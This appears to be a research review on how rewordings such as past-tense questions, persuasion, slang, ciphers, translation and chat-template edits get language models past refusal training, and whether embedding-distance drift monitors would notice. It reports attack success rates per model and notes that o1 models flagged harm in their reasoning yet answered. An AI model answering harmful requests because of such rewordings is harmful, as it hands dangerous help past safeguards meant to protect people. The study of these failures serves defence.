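# Small changes of wording that break AI refusals, and whether input-distance measures can notice them

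## Refusal training, input drift and embedding distance

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using probabilities it learned from a huge body of writing. With only this training, a model will continue almost any text, including a request for something dangerous. Developers therefore add refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. This works well when someone asks plainly, but it can fail when they ask for the same thing in another tense, in an odd format or spelling, or in the voice of a character. These surface-level changes alter how a person makes a request but leave what they ask for nearly the same.

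The same failure can happen with a harmless request. Suppose a cinema runs an assistant with instructions not to reveal how a film ends. One visitor types "Tell me how the film ends" and the assistant declines. Another types "How did the film end?" and the assistant describes the whole last scene. The second visitor may just talk that way, with no intention of tricking the assistant. This assistant is following an instruction, rather than refusing because of its training, but the failure looks the same from outside.

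Many operators watch for trouble by measuring how far incoming requests are from those used to test the model. Changing a request's tense may barely affect this distance, so operators could miss it.

### How a model learns to refuse

The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts, attaches to each the answer the model ought to give, and adjusts the model until those answers become likely. Ordinary prompts come with helpful answers, harmful ones with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that this training minimizes, which in slightly simpler notation is

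L = −E[ Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the target answer, p is the probability the model assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens, and E is the average over the training set. The loss falls as the target answer becomes more probable. The formula has no term for harm, so at this stage the model can learn about harm only from which prompts are paired with refusals.

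Those prompts can be a small part of the training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites earlier work in which making refusals about 5% of the training pairs was often enough for safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. The Allen Institute for AI used a similar share for its open model Olmo 3 Instruct. According to the counts in its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), 110,295 of the 2,152,112 fine-tuning prompts come from safety collections.

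The next stage is preference training, which takes two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. Safety prompts are about 10% of this stage for Olmo 3 Instruct (26,671 of 259,922). According to *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), which uses the same kind of data, the safety pairs teach a model to decline dangerous requests and still help with safe questions that contain sensitive words. The cinema's assistant should likewise decline "Tell me how the film ends" and answer "Tell me when the film ends."

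Some developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. At OpenAI the score used to depend on whether the model had correctly refused. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of that scheme with two prompts that ask for the same information about pyrotechnics. The company's o3 model fully answered the one worded like an engineering calculation and refused the one worded like a request for instructions. For GPT-5 the company changed the reward to r = h × s, where h is the helpfulness of the answer and s its safety, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer then gets a reward of zero, however innocent the prompt looked. In a controlled comparison, the new reward made answers safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses,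 while answers to openly malicious prompts were about equally safe under both rewards. The model still learns from a finite set of prompts, so it still has to generalize to others.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three models to refuse using three methods: plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning, and preference optimization. The choice of method changed how the models computed a refusal internally, but no method spread refusal over many components, preserved the models' general ability and kept refusal easy to correct at the same time.

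No training set can include every phrasing of a request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, point out that the model has to extend its refusals from a few examples per harmful behavior to all the other phrasings. How far it does so depends on the cues it learned, which *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues are close in meaning to the training samples. The model refuses harmless questions when a cue is too broad, which researchers call over-refusal, and answers rephrased harmful requests when a cue is too narrow.

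Studies that Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite found that refusal learned in English largely carries over to other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports less consistent results from 200 harmful test requests translated into 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct gave harmful answers to none of the English originals but to 13.7% of the translated variants. Llama 3.3 70B's rate fell from 13.0% to 5.3%, while Qwen3.5 27B's stayed at or below 0.5% on both sets. The translated set also contains paraphrases and new fillers for the harmful terms, so language is not the only thing that changed, but a low rate in English did not reliably predict a low rate on the variants.

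### Who decides that an answer is harmful

Those percentages are attack success rates, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The refusal rate is the share of a given set of requests that a model declines. The two may not add up to 100%, because a model can answer a harmful request with something useless. Reading thousands of answers by hand takes too long, so researchers use a judge model, a language model that receives the request and the answer and returns a verdict.

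Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured attack success with three judges, and the results depended on the judge. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10, where 10 meant a complete harmful answer. Llama 3 70B labeled each answer "safe" or "unsafe" and was told to use "unsafe" only for answers that gave specific harmful details. The third judge was a fixed rule that didn't use a model. On 100 direct requests to GPT-4o mini, the attack success rate was 1% according to each model judge and 34% according to the rule.

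The number of attempts matters as much as the judge. Researchers often count an attack as successful if any one of several attempts works. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is about 64% when p is 5% and k is 20. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the judge and the number of attempts are also reported.

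### Why operators watch the inputs

A safety assessment yields such numbers for one set of test requests, drawn from a distribution P₀. Once the system is in use, it receives requests from another distribution Pₜ, and an average over P₀ puts no limit on the average over Pₜ. A thousand refusals of "Tell me how the film ends" are weak evidence about "How did the film end?" unless we have reason to think the model treats the two alike. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) make the general point that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot account for real use, so measurement has to continue after release.

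Real users' prompts vary by period, user group and place. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) took English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI models, mostly in 2023 and early 2024. They compared slices of it using MAUVE, a score that is near 1 when two sets of text are alike and near 0 when they are not. Random slices scored 0.96 on average, while slices from different periods scored 0.54, those from different groups of users 0.61, and those from different places only 0.05. Later prompts tended to be longer and to give more explicit instructions about format, and none of these differences looks like misuse.

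Seegmiller and Preum also trained small models on one slice of the data and compared them with models trained on the slice being tested. The mismatched models lost about 44% of comparisons across time and about 87% across user groups, even though the measured shift between user groups was smaller. This contrast is only suggestive, because the two models compared in the time experiments shared some training data from earlier months. The comparisons also measured answer quality and did not test refusal.

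Input drift is a change over time in the inputs a deployed system receives. Drift is benign if the system's safety behavior stays as it was at the assessment, and safety-relevant if that behavior gets worse. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a similar distinction precisely. It calls a shift harmful when the expected loss under the current inputs, Rₜ, rises too far above the expected loss under the original inputs, R₀. For refusal, the loss can be 1 when a harmful request gets a harmful answer and 0 when it does not. It makes sense to average only over harmful requests, because otherwise a rise in their number would count as a change in the model.

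Computing Rₜ requires knowing which answers were harmful. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) observe in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that such labels are often late or missing, so operators commonly track the input data, even though a shift in the data does not reveal its effect on the model. An operator could run a judge over all the traffic, but the judge makes errors of its own and has to process private conversations. Privacy was a recurring worry at the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues. Other methods estimate errors without labels. One, described in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), trains a second model to predict the first model's mistakes, so it relies on the second model to generalize.

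The usual monitor compares new inputs with a set of other inputs, called the reference set. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which studies filters for toxic comments, compares a recent batch with a reference batch that represents the conditions the filter started from.

### Measuring distance between texts

To compute the distance between texts, one first converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Developers train embedding models to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces 384 numbers per text. An input-distance measure is any number that describes how far new inputs are from a reference set.

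Cosine distance depends on the angle between two embeddings u and v:

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine distance is 0 when two embeddings point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. For example, suppose "Tell me how the film ends" has the made-up embedding u = (2, 1, 2) and "How did the film end?" has v = (2, 2, 1). Their dot product is 2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 8, and each vector has length √9 = 3, so the distance is 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11. A question about parking with the embedding (1, 2, −2) would be at distance 1 from the first request.

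*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) uses the cosine distance between a clean prompt and a tampered copy as a proxy for change in meaning. An operator seldom has such a pair, because users send only their own wording, not the version used in the test. The operator can instead average the embeddings of the reference set and measure each new text's distance from that average. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) does this for a model's responses, but the same calculation works for prompts. It converts each distance d to a score z = (d − m) / s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the distance for known safe responses.

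For whole batches, the simplest measure is the distance between batch averages, ‖x̄ − ȳ‖, where x̄ is the average embedding of the reference set and ȳ that of the new batch. It takes little compute, but averaging dilutes changes that affect only a few requests. If the embedding of one request in a hundred moves by some distance and the rest don't change, the average moves by at most a hundredth of that distance.

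Mahalanobis distance takes into account that embeddings vary more in some directions than in others:

D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here μ is the mean of the reference set and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers in the embeddings vary and how they vary together. When they vary independently, the formula measures distance in standard deviations. A step of 2 counts as 4 in a direction where the reference texts have a standard deviation of 0.5, and as 0.5 where the standard deviation is 4. An unusual text can therefore stand out even if its ordinary distance from the mean is small. Estimating Σ requires many reference texts, because with 384 numbers per embedding it has more than 70,000 distinct entries.

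Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two distributions P and Q through a kernel k, a function that is large for similar texts and small for dissimilar ones:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

The texts x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ from Q. The result is above zero if texts resemble others from their own batch more than they resemble texts from the other batch. A common kernel is the Gaussian, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how close two texts must be to count as similar. With this kernel, MMD is zero only when the two distributions of embeddings are identical, so in principle it also detects changes that leave the average unchanged, such as a wider spread. With a finite sample, noise can still hide a small change.

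Any of these numbers can serve as a detector's score. The AUROC is the usual measure of how well a score separates harmful from harmless inputs. It is the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if two harmful inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the harmful input scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC doesn't show what threshold to use for flagging inputs, or how many false alarms a given threshold would produce when nearly all traffic is harmless.

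### Small distance, broken refusal

Distance and refusal can combine in four ways. In the cinema they look like this:

| | Refusal unchanged | Refusal broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Small distance** | "Tell me how the movie ends" gets a refusal; no alarm | "How did the film end?" gets the ending; no alarm |
| **Large distance** | A flood of parking questions arrives and the ending stays secret; false alarm | A request in a strange code gets the ending; the alarm is right |

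Inputs that move a large distance without changing a model's behavior are a nuisance, and they are common in other kinds of machine learning. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, looks closely at four datasets on which accuracy did not fall by a harmful margin. Several standard detectors, including Mahalanobis distance and MMD, still distinguished the shifted data from the original with an AUROC of at least 0.9. Such alarms waste an operator's time and may reduce their trust in the monitor.

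The dangerous case is a rewording that breaks refusal while the measured input distance stays small. The assessment then no longer describes what the system does, and the monitor gives no warning. This is a real possibility, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion broke refusals in leading 2024 models by changing only the tense of the requests. Research still has to establish how often surface-level changes break refusal at a small measured distance, and whether any input-distance measure can distinguish those requests from ordinary variation.

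## Requests rewritten in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested past-tense rewrites on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten kinds of harm, including fraud, malware and harassment. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each request 20 times as a question about the past, and the researchers sent the rewrites to the model under test. They counted the attack on a request as successful if at least one rewrite got a harmful answer. Both models ran at temperature 1, where each token is chosen partly by chance, so both the rewrites and the answers varied.

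For a question about how a film ends, the 20 attempts might include "How did the film end?", "What happened in the last scene?" and "How did things turn out for the hero?" The researchers deliberately left out known tricks, such as ordering the model to begin its answer with "Sure".

According to the GPT-4 judge, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests and to 88% of the same requests rewritten in the past tense. The past-tense rate was 65% with Llama 3 70B as the judge and 73% with the rule-based judge. The table lists the rates under the GPT-4 judge for all ten models, with 20 rewrites per request in the last two columns.

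| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

The judges disagreed about the size of the effect, but the past tense raised the success rate for every model under every judge. The success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 53% with GPT-4 as the judge but 25% with Llama 3 70B. Llama 3 8B was the most resistant model, with rates of 27% and 9% under the same two judges, but it ran with a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) that told it to avoid harmful content, so its training may not fully explain its resistance.

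A model can withstand very strange-looking input and still fail on an ordinary-looking question. R2D2's developers had trained it to resist strings of odd characters that a search program tunes until a model stops refusing, but this did little against past-tense questions. Similarly, strings of this kind that researchers had tuned on another model broke only 1% of GPT-4o's refusals, while past-tense rewrites broke 65%, according to the Llama 3 70B judge.

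### One attempt and twenty attempts

The 88% figure includes every request for which at least one of up to 20 rewrites got a harmful answer. With a single rewrite, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 57% of the requests.

If past-tense requests became common through drift, the share that got harmful answers would be close to the one-attempt rate of 57%, because someone who happens to write in the past tense sends one wording and reads one answer. The 20-attempt rate is more realistic for an attacker, who can keep rewording until something works. Even for drift, 57% is a rough estimate, because GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the questions on instruction and real users may phrase theirs differently.

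If every rewrite had an independent 57% chance of success on every request, 20 rewrites would succeed at least once on more than 99.99% of requests. The actual figure was 88%, and for many models the success rate began to level off after about 10 attempts. So the requests must differ a lot, since some succeed almost immediately and others fail on all 20 rewrites. But on a different set of 50 requests, 100 attempts each were enough to get every request past GPT-4o's refusals.

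Andriushchenko and Flammarion give no success rate for direct requests sent 20 times without changes, and repetition alone can break refusals. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each in their original wording. The model had refused all 50 when it answered once, but with 100 answers per request, a judge based on Qwen3 found at least one harmful answer for half of them. Repetition may explain some of GPT-4o's rise from 57% to 88%, but it cannot explain the jump from 1% to 57%, because the 57% comes from a single rewrite.

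The number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. In the same study, an attack that repeatedly rephrases a request beat one that wraps it in science fiction by 32 percentage points on the model Vicuna, when the rephrasing attack could collect up to 25 answers per request and the other got one. When both could collect five answers, the rephrasing attack lost by 50 points. The researchers had also cut the rephrasing attack's separate searches from five to one, so the limit on answers may not account for the whole reversal.

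Retrying doesn't always raise the success rate so much. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a different attack on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11.93% of tries, and 44% of the time when the attacker could retry. On GPT-4o, the same attack's success rate rose from 4.53% to 9%.

The work by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues is also a reason for caution about the rule-based judge. Rules of this type count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. When the researchers translated requests into languages with little training data, the success rate was 96.0% under such a rule and 2.7% under the Qwen3 judge. They reviewed 50 answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

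### Reasoning models and input filters

Past-tense rewrites often succeeded against OpenAI's o1 models, even though these models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which could help them detect that the tense makes no difference. OpenAI also trained that reasoning on its usage policies. Under the GPT-4 judge, the rewrites succeeded on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% to o1-preview. Under the Llama 3 70B judge, they succeeded on 50% for both.

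When the attack succeeded, the summary of the model's reasoning often mentioned that the request might be harmful, which suggests that the model had detected the danger. It answered anyway because the question was about history. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add that many of the answers were less useful to an attacker than the success rates suggest. For example, o1 might give general advice on writing an article when the original request was for the article itself.

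OpenAI had also placed input filters in front of the o1 models to block potentially harmful requests. On average, the filters blocked 78% of direct requests and 27% of past-tense ones. This is as close as the study comes to testing an input monitor. The researchers had no access to the filters and didn't tune the rewrites against them, so the change of tense alone got many more requests through. We can't conclude that a distance measure would do equally badly, because OpenAI's filters may work completely differently.

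### Whether the rewrite asks for the same thing

The models may often have been right to answer. Historians, journalists and students ask how people did terrible things, and a model that refused all such questions would be useless to them. The rewriting also changed more than the tense, since it turned many instructions to produce something into questions about what people had done.

Putting a request in the past tense can change only its wording, or it can also change what is being requested. "Tell me how the film ends" and "How did the film end?" have the same answer, which gives away the ending. But if "Write a post that gives away the ending" becomes "How did people give away film endings in the 2020s?", the assistant can describe forum threads and careless headlines without revealing anything about the film.

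The results by type of harm fit this distinction fairly well. For most models, the attack worked almost every time on malware, fraud and economic harm. It worked less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, and it sometimes failed on very specific requests, such as a poem glorifying a particular event. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the weaker categories contain words that trigger a refusal in any tense. Another possible reason is that a question about the past can get general know-how from a model but is an awkward way to ask for a new poem.

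*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether models grant a small request more readily after refusing a large one. Among refused benchmark requests whose type was unanimously agreed, 91.7% asked for content that someone could use. Changing the requested output removed the refusal. If past-tense rewrites also change the requested output, that may explain some of their success.

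The judging method answers part of the objection, because the judges compared each answer with the original harmful request, not the rewritten question. GPT-4's instructions also ruled out the top mark for legitimate answers and alternative suggestions. An overview of how people spoil films should therefore fail if the original request was for a spoiler. But the judges did make mistakes, such as counting the vague o1 answers as successes. For GPT-4o, the 65% from Llama 3 70B may be safer to use, because that judge's instructions explicitly required specific details.

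*GuidedBench* (2025) deals with the problem earlier, when choosing the test questions, by leaving out those whose answers would also serve a harmless question with little change. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not sort their requests this way, so we don't know how much of the effect would remain on the stricter set.

Future-tense rewrites provide a partial control, because they also turn instructions into questions. They succeeded less often than past-tense rewrites on all ten models under the GPT-4 judge, with the largest differences on GPT-3.5 Turbo (25% against 74%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (5% against 53%). The question form therefore can't fully explain why past-tense rewrites work, but it may contribute, since future-tense rewrites beat direct requests on every model, often by a wide margin. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the past tense may work better than the future because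 harmful requests about future or hypothetical events are more common in refusal data, or because models treat past events as more innocent than plans.

The paper's appendix should give the instructions for writing future-tense questions, but both the preprint and the version published at the ICLR conference repeat the past-tense instructions there. This is probably a copying error, because Claude's two rates would be unlikely to differ by 48 points if GPT-3.5 Turbo had received the same instructions in both experiments. Still, readers can't check what the future-tense instructions were, so the contrast between the two tenses needs support from another source.

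### Retests on later models

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, December 2025) provides some of that support with a retest. Said and Sani wrote 60 harmful prompts about threats in West Africa, including local fraud schemes, exam cheating, homemade firearms and election interference. They put each prompt into four time frames in both English and Hausa, and sent every version once to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. The 1,440 evaluations include only one attempt per version and model, so the results are more comparable to the one-attempt rate than to the 20-attempt rate.

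Across both languages, the models gave safe answers to 40.0% of present-tense prompts, 15.6% of past-tense prompts and 57.2% of future-tense prompts. The results for English alone were:

| Model | Present: safe | Past: safe | Future: safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 16.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.7% | 8.3% | 41.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 40.0% | 15.0% | 56.7% |

The past tense made every model less safe. The evidence that the future tense makes models safer is weaker. For GPT-5.1 in English, the difference between present and future is one prompt out of 60.

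These prompts isolate tense somewhat better than the earlier rewrites, because the present-tense example that Said and Sani give is already a "how to" question. But the past and future versions also add time phrases. For the film question, the three versions would be "How does the film end?", "Five years ago, how did the film end?" and "Ten years in the future, how will the film end?" The last one asks for a prediction, and a model may decline to make one, or make a useless one, for reasons that have little to do with harm.

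Overall, the models also gave harmful answers to 60% of the present-tense prompts, compared with 1% of the direct requests for GPT-4o in the 2024 study. Perhaps the 2025 models had never learned to refuse firmly on topics like exam cheating. The retest is therefore good evidence about the direction of the effect, but weaker evidence about how often a change of tense overturns a firm refusal.

Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers, and human experts who checked 270 of them agreed with it 86.7% of the time. Most of the disagreements were over harmful answers that the judge had rated safe, so the true safety rates may be lower. The judge also seemed lenient toward its own model family. In a separate check, it rated 26.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers safe, while GPT-4o rated 18.0% of them safe. According to Said and Sani, the most common type of unsafe answer presented usable harmful information as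 a history lesson.

*ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) also found that past-tense rewrites can break refusals, but its success rates differed from the original study's. It tested four small open models from 2024, again with JailbreakBench requests and 20 rewrites of each. Success rates ranged from 28% for OLMo 2 7B to 51% for Qwen2.5 7B. Both studies tested Gemma 2 9B, and the rate was 38% in *ASGuard* and 74% in the original. *ASGuard* used GPT-4.1 as the judge, which may explain some of the difference.

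Newer image generators show a similar pattern. Mukhopadhyay (2026) found in *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* that past-tense requests were more effective than future-tense ones on models including GPT-Image-2.

Attacks in general may be getting harder. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, counting an attack as successful only if a judge found that the answer was complete and matched the original intent. Success rates were mostly lower on newer models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers by 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in the benchmark's earlier version. The smaller increase could mean that systems now detect attacks, that they fail to interpret the disguised prompts, or that the judge fails to interpret the disguised answers. Neither result is specific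 to tense. Past-tense questions contain no disguise that a model could misinterpret, so a general decline might not apply to them. No one appears to have published a retest of past-tense requests on text models released in 2026.

### Training a model to refuse past-tense requests

If models answer past-tense requests because their refusal data lacks them, adding some should help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They took 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 harmful requests, paired each with a refusal, and mixed them with ordinary conversations so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. They tested the model on the other 50 requests. They varied the share of refusals between runs by changing only the number of ordinary conversations, from roughly 900 to more than 19,000.

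| Refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The attack success rates come from the GPT-4 judge. Wrong refusals were counted on 100 harmless requests about the same topics as the harmful ones. With 5% refusals in the training mix, the attack stopped working, but the model refused 22% of the harmless requests, up from 3%. In the cinema example, an assistant trained this way would keep the ending secret in both tenses, but it might also refuse to say when the film ended last night. The 2% mix caused fewer wrong refusals, but the attack still worked on about a quarter of the test requests.

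The repair carried over to requests that the model had not seen in training. But those requests were also past-tense questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about other rewordings. The harmless requests in the test shared the topics of the harmful ones, and the researchers did not test ordinary history questions separately, so the results don't show how often the repaired model refuses a plain question about the past.

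Park and colleagues repeated the repair on open models and got worse results than those for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 5% refusals in the mix had worked. With the same 5%, the attack's success on Qwen2.5 7B fell only from 51% to 47%. With 30% it fell to zero, but the model then refused 98.5% of a set of difficult harmless requests, compared with 12.9% before. On Gemma 2 9B, the 5% mix stopped the attack, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, dropped from 72.2 to 43.1. The right amount of refusal data therefore depends on the model.

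Their own method is more targeted. It looks for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that are active in successful past-tense attacks but not in failed ones. It then learns how strongly to scale the output of those heads, fine-tunes the model with the scaling in place, and removes the scaling afterward. On Qwen2.5, this cut the attack's success rate to 8% and barely affected the MMLU score, but wrong refusals still rose from 12.9% to 70.5%.

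### The explanation and its bearing on distance

Andriushchenko and Flammarion think past-tense requests get past refusals mainly because they lie outside the distribution of the refusal data. They also try to explain why refusals would carry over to other languages but not to another tense. A model may represent a sentence and its translation similarly internally, so what it learns about one applies to the other. It has to represent the past and present tenses differently because they mean different things.

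The repair experiment supports the first idea, since adding past-tense examples changed the behavior. The second idea was a hypothesis, and the researchers did not examine the models' internals to test it. Neuwinger and colleagues' uneven results across 60 languages also suggest that refusals carry over to translations better in some models than in others.

Park and colleagues examined the models' internal activity. A simple classifier using the activity of a single attention head in Llama 3.1 8B could tell past-tense from present-tense prompts with up to 77% accuracy. Switching off the heads linked to the attack lowered its success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points across the four models, while switching off random heads lowered it by about 1 or 2 points. These heads therefore seem to contribute to the failure, but most successful attacks still worked without them. Park and colleagues conclude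 that the model detects the harm but the signal for "past tense" keeps the refusal from starting, which matches the o1 summaries.

A past-tense request could be unlike the model's refusal training data and still score as normal on an operator's monitor. The phrase "outside the distribution of the refusal data" suggests a large distance, but that distance is from the examples used to train the model to refuse. The monitor compares requests with its own reference set, using an embedding model that may never have been trained on those examples. A reference set drawn from real traffic would contain plenty of harmless past-tense questions, and the embedding model may also place both tenses close together because their meanings are so similar.

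Andriushchenko and Flammarion report no embedding distances, and no other study appears to have measured them between harmful requests and their past-tense rewrites. The measurement would take little compute. Researchers could embed each request and its rewrites, then compare the distances between them with the distances between ordinary paraphrases and with the spread of normal traffic. It would also help to separate the rewrites that broke a refusal from those that failed, because a monitor could catch the successful rewrites only if they lay farther out.

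## Changes of format, spelling and tone

Besides varying tense, people misspell words, use slang, switch languages, paste in several questions at once, and plead or flatter. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 changes on the same requests, so the effects of the changes can be compared.

The test set has 440 requests, ten on each of 44 topics, all worded as instructions. The topics include violent crime but also legal advice, which many developers allow, so even careful models comply with some of the requests. The researchers rewrote every request in 20 ways and sent the rewrites to eight models. A small judge model, fine-tuned on human verdicts, compared each answer with the original request. The compliance rate is the share of requests for which the judge found that the answer gave substantial help. With the original wording, the rate ranged from 16% for GPT-3.5 Turbo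 to 68% for OpenChat 3.5, and it was 30% for GPT-4o.

The table gives the change in compliance, in percentage points, for each rewrite.

| Rewrite | GPT-4o | Range over eight models |
|---|---|---|
| *Writing style* | | |
| Question | +2 | −13 to +2 |
| Misspellings | +5 | −2 to +12 |
| Slang | +12 | −11 to +12 |
| Uncommon dialect | +14 | −4 to +14 |
| Technical terms | +19 | +8 to +19 |
| Role play | +5 | −4 to +30 |
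| *Persuasion* | | |
| Logical appeal | +60 | +11 to +67 |
| Authority endorsement | +61 | +20 to +61 |
| Misrepresentation | +65 | +22 to +66 |
| Evidence-based persuasion | +52 | 0 to +52 |
| Expert endorsement | +60 | +16 to +61 |
| *Encoding* | | |
| ASCII codes | +12 | −68 to +12 |
| Caesar cipher | +16 | −67 to +16 |
| Morse code | −20 | −68 to −16 |
| Atbash cipher | −30 | −68 to −16 |
| *Translation* | | |
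| French | +2 | −1 to +8 |
| Chinese | +2 | −3 to +15 |
| Malayalam | −4 | −58 to +55 |
| Tamil | +1 | −49 to +56 |
| Marathi | 0 | −28 to +60 |

The rewriting in the past-tense experiments also turned instructions into questions, so the question form could have caused some of the effect. The question row helps separate the two changes. For GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, which appear in both studies, the question form alone changed compliance by at most 2 points. The two studies used different requests and judges, but the question form probably explains little of GPT-4o's jump from 1% to 57%.

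### Whether larger edits do more damage

In the cinema example, a misspelled request might be "Tel me how teh film ends" and a technical one "Describe the narrative resolution of the third act." A Caesar cipher shifts every letter along the alphabet, turning the request into nonsense words. If larger edits did more damage to refusals, misspellings would do the least and ciphers the most.

Misspellings had little effect, but ciphers mostly lowered compliance, in several cases to zero. Most models could not read the code or could not answer in it, and the judge counted nonsense as a refusal. GPT-4o could handle two of the four codes, and its compliance rose only on those two. The researchers also surrounded each coded request with examples that taught the model the code, so the input changed much more than it would with a new spelling.

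Translation into Malayalam shows the same split, raising Gemma 7B's compliance by 55 points and lowering Mistral 7B's by 58. A rewrite seems to raise compliance most when the model still understands the request well enough to help but has not learned to refuse it in that form. This depends on the model as much as on the edit, and later models differ too. In *Safety in Batches?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that hides requests in a kind of encryption. It succeeded on 85% of JailbreakBench requests to Gemini 3 Flash, 22% to GPT-5.3 Chat and 12% to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

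Among the writing styles, only technical terms raised compliance for all eight models. A monitor can easily notice a cipher, but a request in technical vocabulary reads like an ordinary question from a specialist.

Persuasion produced the biggest increases, but it changes a request's content as well as its wording. "Film scholars recommend knowing the ending in advance, so tell me how it ends" gives the assistant a new claim and a reason to comply, and a human employee might give way too. Role play also adds content, since it puts the request into a scene or gives someone a character. The persuasion figures may be somewhat too high. Xie and colleagues noticed that persuasive requests sometimes got bulleted lists that looked helpful but did not do what the original request asked, and in at least one case their judge wrongly scored such a list as compliance.

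Excluding persuasion, role play and encoding, the largest rise for GPT-4o was 19 points. That is much smaller than the effect of the past tense on the same model, although *SORRY-Bench* starts from a higher base rate and includes many milder requests.

### Chat templates and fixed openings

Before a chat model receives a user's message, software puts it into a chat template, a fixed frame of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. When Xie and colleagues left out those markers, Llama 2 7B's compliance rose from 14% to 44%, Llama 2 70B's from 12% to 28%, and Gemma 7B's from 18% to 26%. Compliance barely changed for the two Llama 3 models. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024), a study of eight open models, found that adding a space to the end of the template reliably led models to give unsafe answers.

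Visitors to a website usually can't edit the template, so these failures are more likely to come from an operator's software update than from a change in users. A monitor that embeds only the users' messages would not detect a change to the template.

Applications also often require answers in a fixed format, such as a form with named fields. No one seems to have measured how that requirement alone affects refusal. The closest evidence comes from prefilling, in which a developer writes the first words of the model's answer, sometimes to enforce a format. When those words signaled agreement, compliance rose from 22% to 76% for Llama 3 8B and from 18% to 37% for Gemma 7B. The agreement itself could account for the rise, so a fairer test of format would prefill something neutral, such as an opening bracket.

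### Several requests in one prompt

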